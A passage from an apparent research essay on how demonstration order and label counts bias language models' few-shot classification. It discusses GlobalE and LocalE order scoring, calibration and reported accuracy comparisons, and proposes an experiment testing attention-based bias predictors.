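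Someone would have to fit these numbers for each model, because Lu and colleagues found that the best label patterns differed between models, and a model whose suppressors outweigh its readers would have a negative $r$. The predictor also predicts the same lean for every prompt with the same counts and last label, whatever the reviews are about.

The model's output on a content-free input such as "N/A" does depend on the content of the demonstrations. This test takes one run of the model, and the model's preference among the labels on that input is the predicted bias. The test can miss a bias that comes from the vocabulary of the real texts, as with the hate-speech tweets. It also doesn't capture all the effects of order. When Lu and colleagues used this method to calibrate the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely from one order to another.

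Lu and colleagues proposed two scores that rank orders without any labelled test data. They let the model continue the prompt in each order, which produces new examples in the style of the demonstrations. They discarded the generated labels, pooled the inputs and had the model classify them with each order. Their global entropy score is

$$\text{GlobalE} = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the inputs that get label $v$. If an order splits the inputs evenly between two labels, it scores 0.69. If it gives one label to 90% of them, it scores 0.33. The local entropy score, LocalE, applies the same formula to the label probabilities for each input and averages the results, so it penalises orders that make the model very confident about everything.

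Lu and colleagues used the four highest-scoring of 24 orders. Averaged over eleven tasks, accuracy rose by a relative 13% with GlobalE and 9.6% with LocalE. On SST-2, GlobalE raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, while the four orders that were actually best reached 86.1%. The largest GPT-3 gained nothing on SST-2, where its accuracy was already 93.9%.

GlobalE measures lopsided answers directly, so it is closer to a bias predictor than any attention score tested so far. The shares $p_v$ also show which label the prompt favours. GlobalE's weakness is the assumption that the generated inputs contain an even mix of classes. If most inputs are positive, the fairest order may get a low score.

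Later tests of these scores disagree. In *LAMPO* (2024), which studied classification into ordered categories, GlobalE generally did better than ordinary few-shot prompting. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, found almost no benefit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are average accuracies over five classification datasets:

| Method | 4 demonstrations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
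| GlobalE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| LocalE | 72.2% | 73.8% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| PLR | 73.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

PLR, their own method, tries many orders on labelled examples and gradually concentrates on those that resemble the most accurate ones. The difference from the earlier results may come from the model. Bad orders made GPT-2's answers very lopsided, and a score that detects lopsided answers can't help much if a newer model rarely gives them. Two of the datasets, TREC and SST-5, also have classes of unequal size, so the order with the most even answers may not be the most accurate.

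With enough labelled examples, we can test demonstration orders directly instead of predicting which will be biased. Li and colleagues found that, in classification, choosing among 16 to 32 orders with a labelled development set gave over 98% of the best order's accuracy. About 250 labelled examples were enough. An average order may come fairly close to that, since rearranging the demonstrations usually changed accuracy by only a couple of points. The best orders for one mathematics dataset did no better than random ones on another, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each task.

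No published study seems to have compared an attention-based score with these alternatives on the same prompts. Batorski and Swoboda's comparison doesn't include an attention-based score. *Affinity and Diversity* (2025) calculates scores from a model's internal representations and relates them to accuracy across sets of demonstrations, but accuracy doesn't show which label a prompt favours.

### A test that could decide

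A fair test would start with one model, one pair of labels and a balanced set of test inputs. The experimenters would fit both the attention model and the basic predictor on balanced or mildly imbalanced prompts, say twelve demonstrations split six to six or eight to four, in random orders. The attention model needs the constants in Gao and Gao's formula, a term for position, the effect of each head's attention on the label logits, and a label prior. The basic predictor needs only $b$, $\beta$ and $r$.

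The experimenters would then freeze both and publish their predictions for prompts outside the fitted range, such as those with an eleven-to-one label ratio or with all the Positive demonstrations before all the Negative ones. They would run the model only after publishing, and compare the average errors in nats because accuracy can barely change even when the lean changes a lot.

Researchers should measure the bias separately for positive and negative test inputs. In the softmax account, the correct label loses more from being in the minority than it gains from being in the majority, whereas the basic predictor shifts predictions for both kinds of input by the same amount. If the real shifts are unequal in the way the softmax account predicts, attention measurements should predict bias better than the basic predictor does.

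The two predictors might still do equally well, because the formula depends largely on label counts. That would show only that measuring attention doesn't improve on counting labels, and attention could still contribute to the bias. To separate the predictors, experimenters could keep the label sequence and change the reviews, for instance by replacing clear praise with lukewarm praise. The basic predictor would predict the same bias for all of these prompts. Attention measured in a single run on "N/A" might distinguish them, but it would have to do so better than the model's own answer to "N/A", which comes from the same run and already includes the effects of the later heads and MLPs. Repeating the calculation with random heads from the same layers would show whether it matters that the reader heads were used.

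Another version would keep the sentences fixed and change only their labels. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) does this with models that make predictions from tables of data, and tests whether one set of weights can explain the results for every assignment of labels. With six demonstrations and two labels, there are 64 assignments. If one set of attention weights explained a language model's answers to all of them, the model would be taking a weighted vote, and we could predict majority label bias by adding up the weights for each label. Gao and Gao's repeat signal suggests that the weights will change in at least some prompts, particularly when the labels go from all different to partly repeated. We would then have to predict that change as well.
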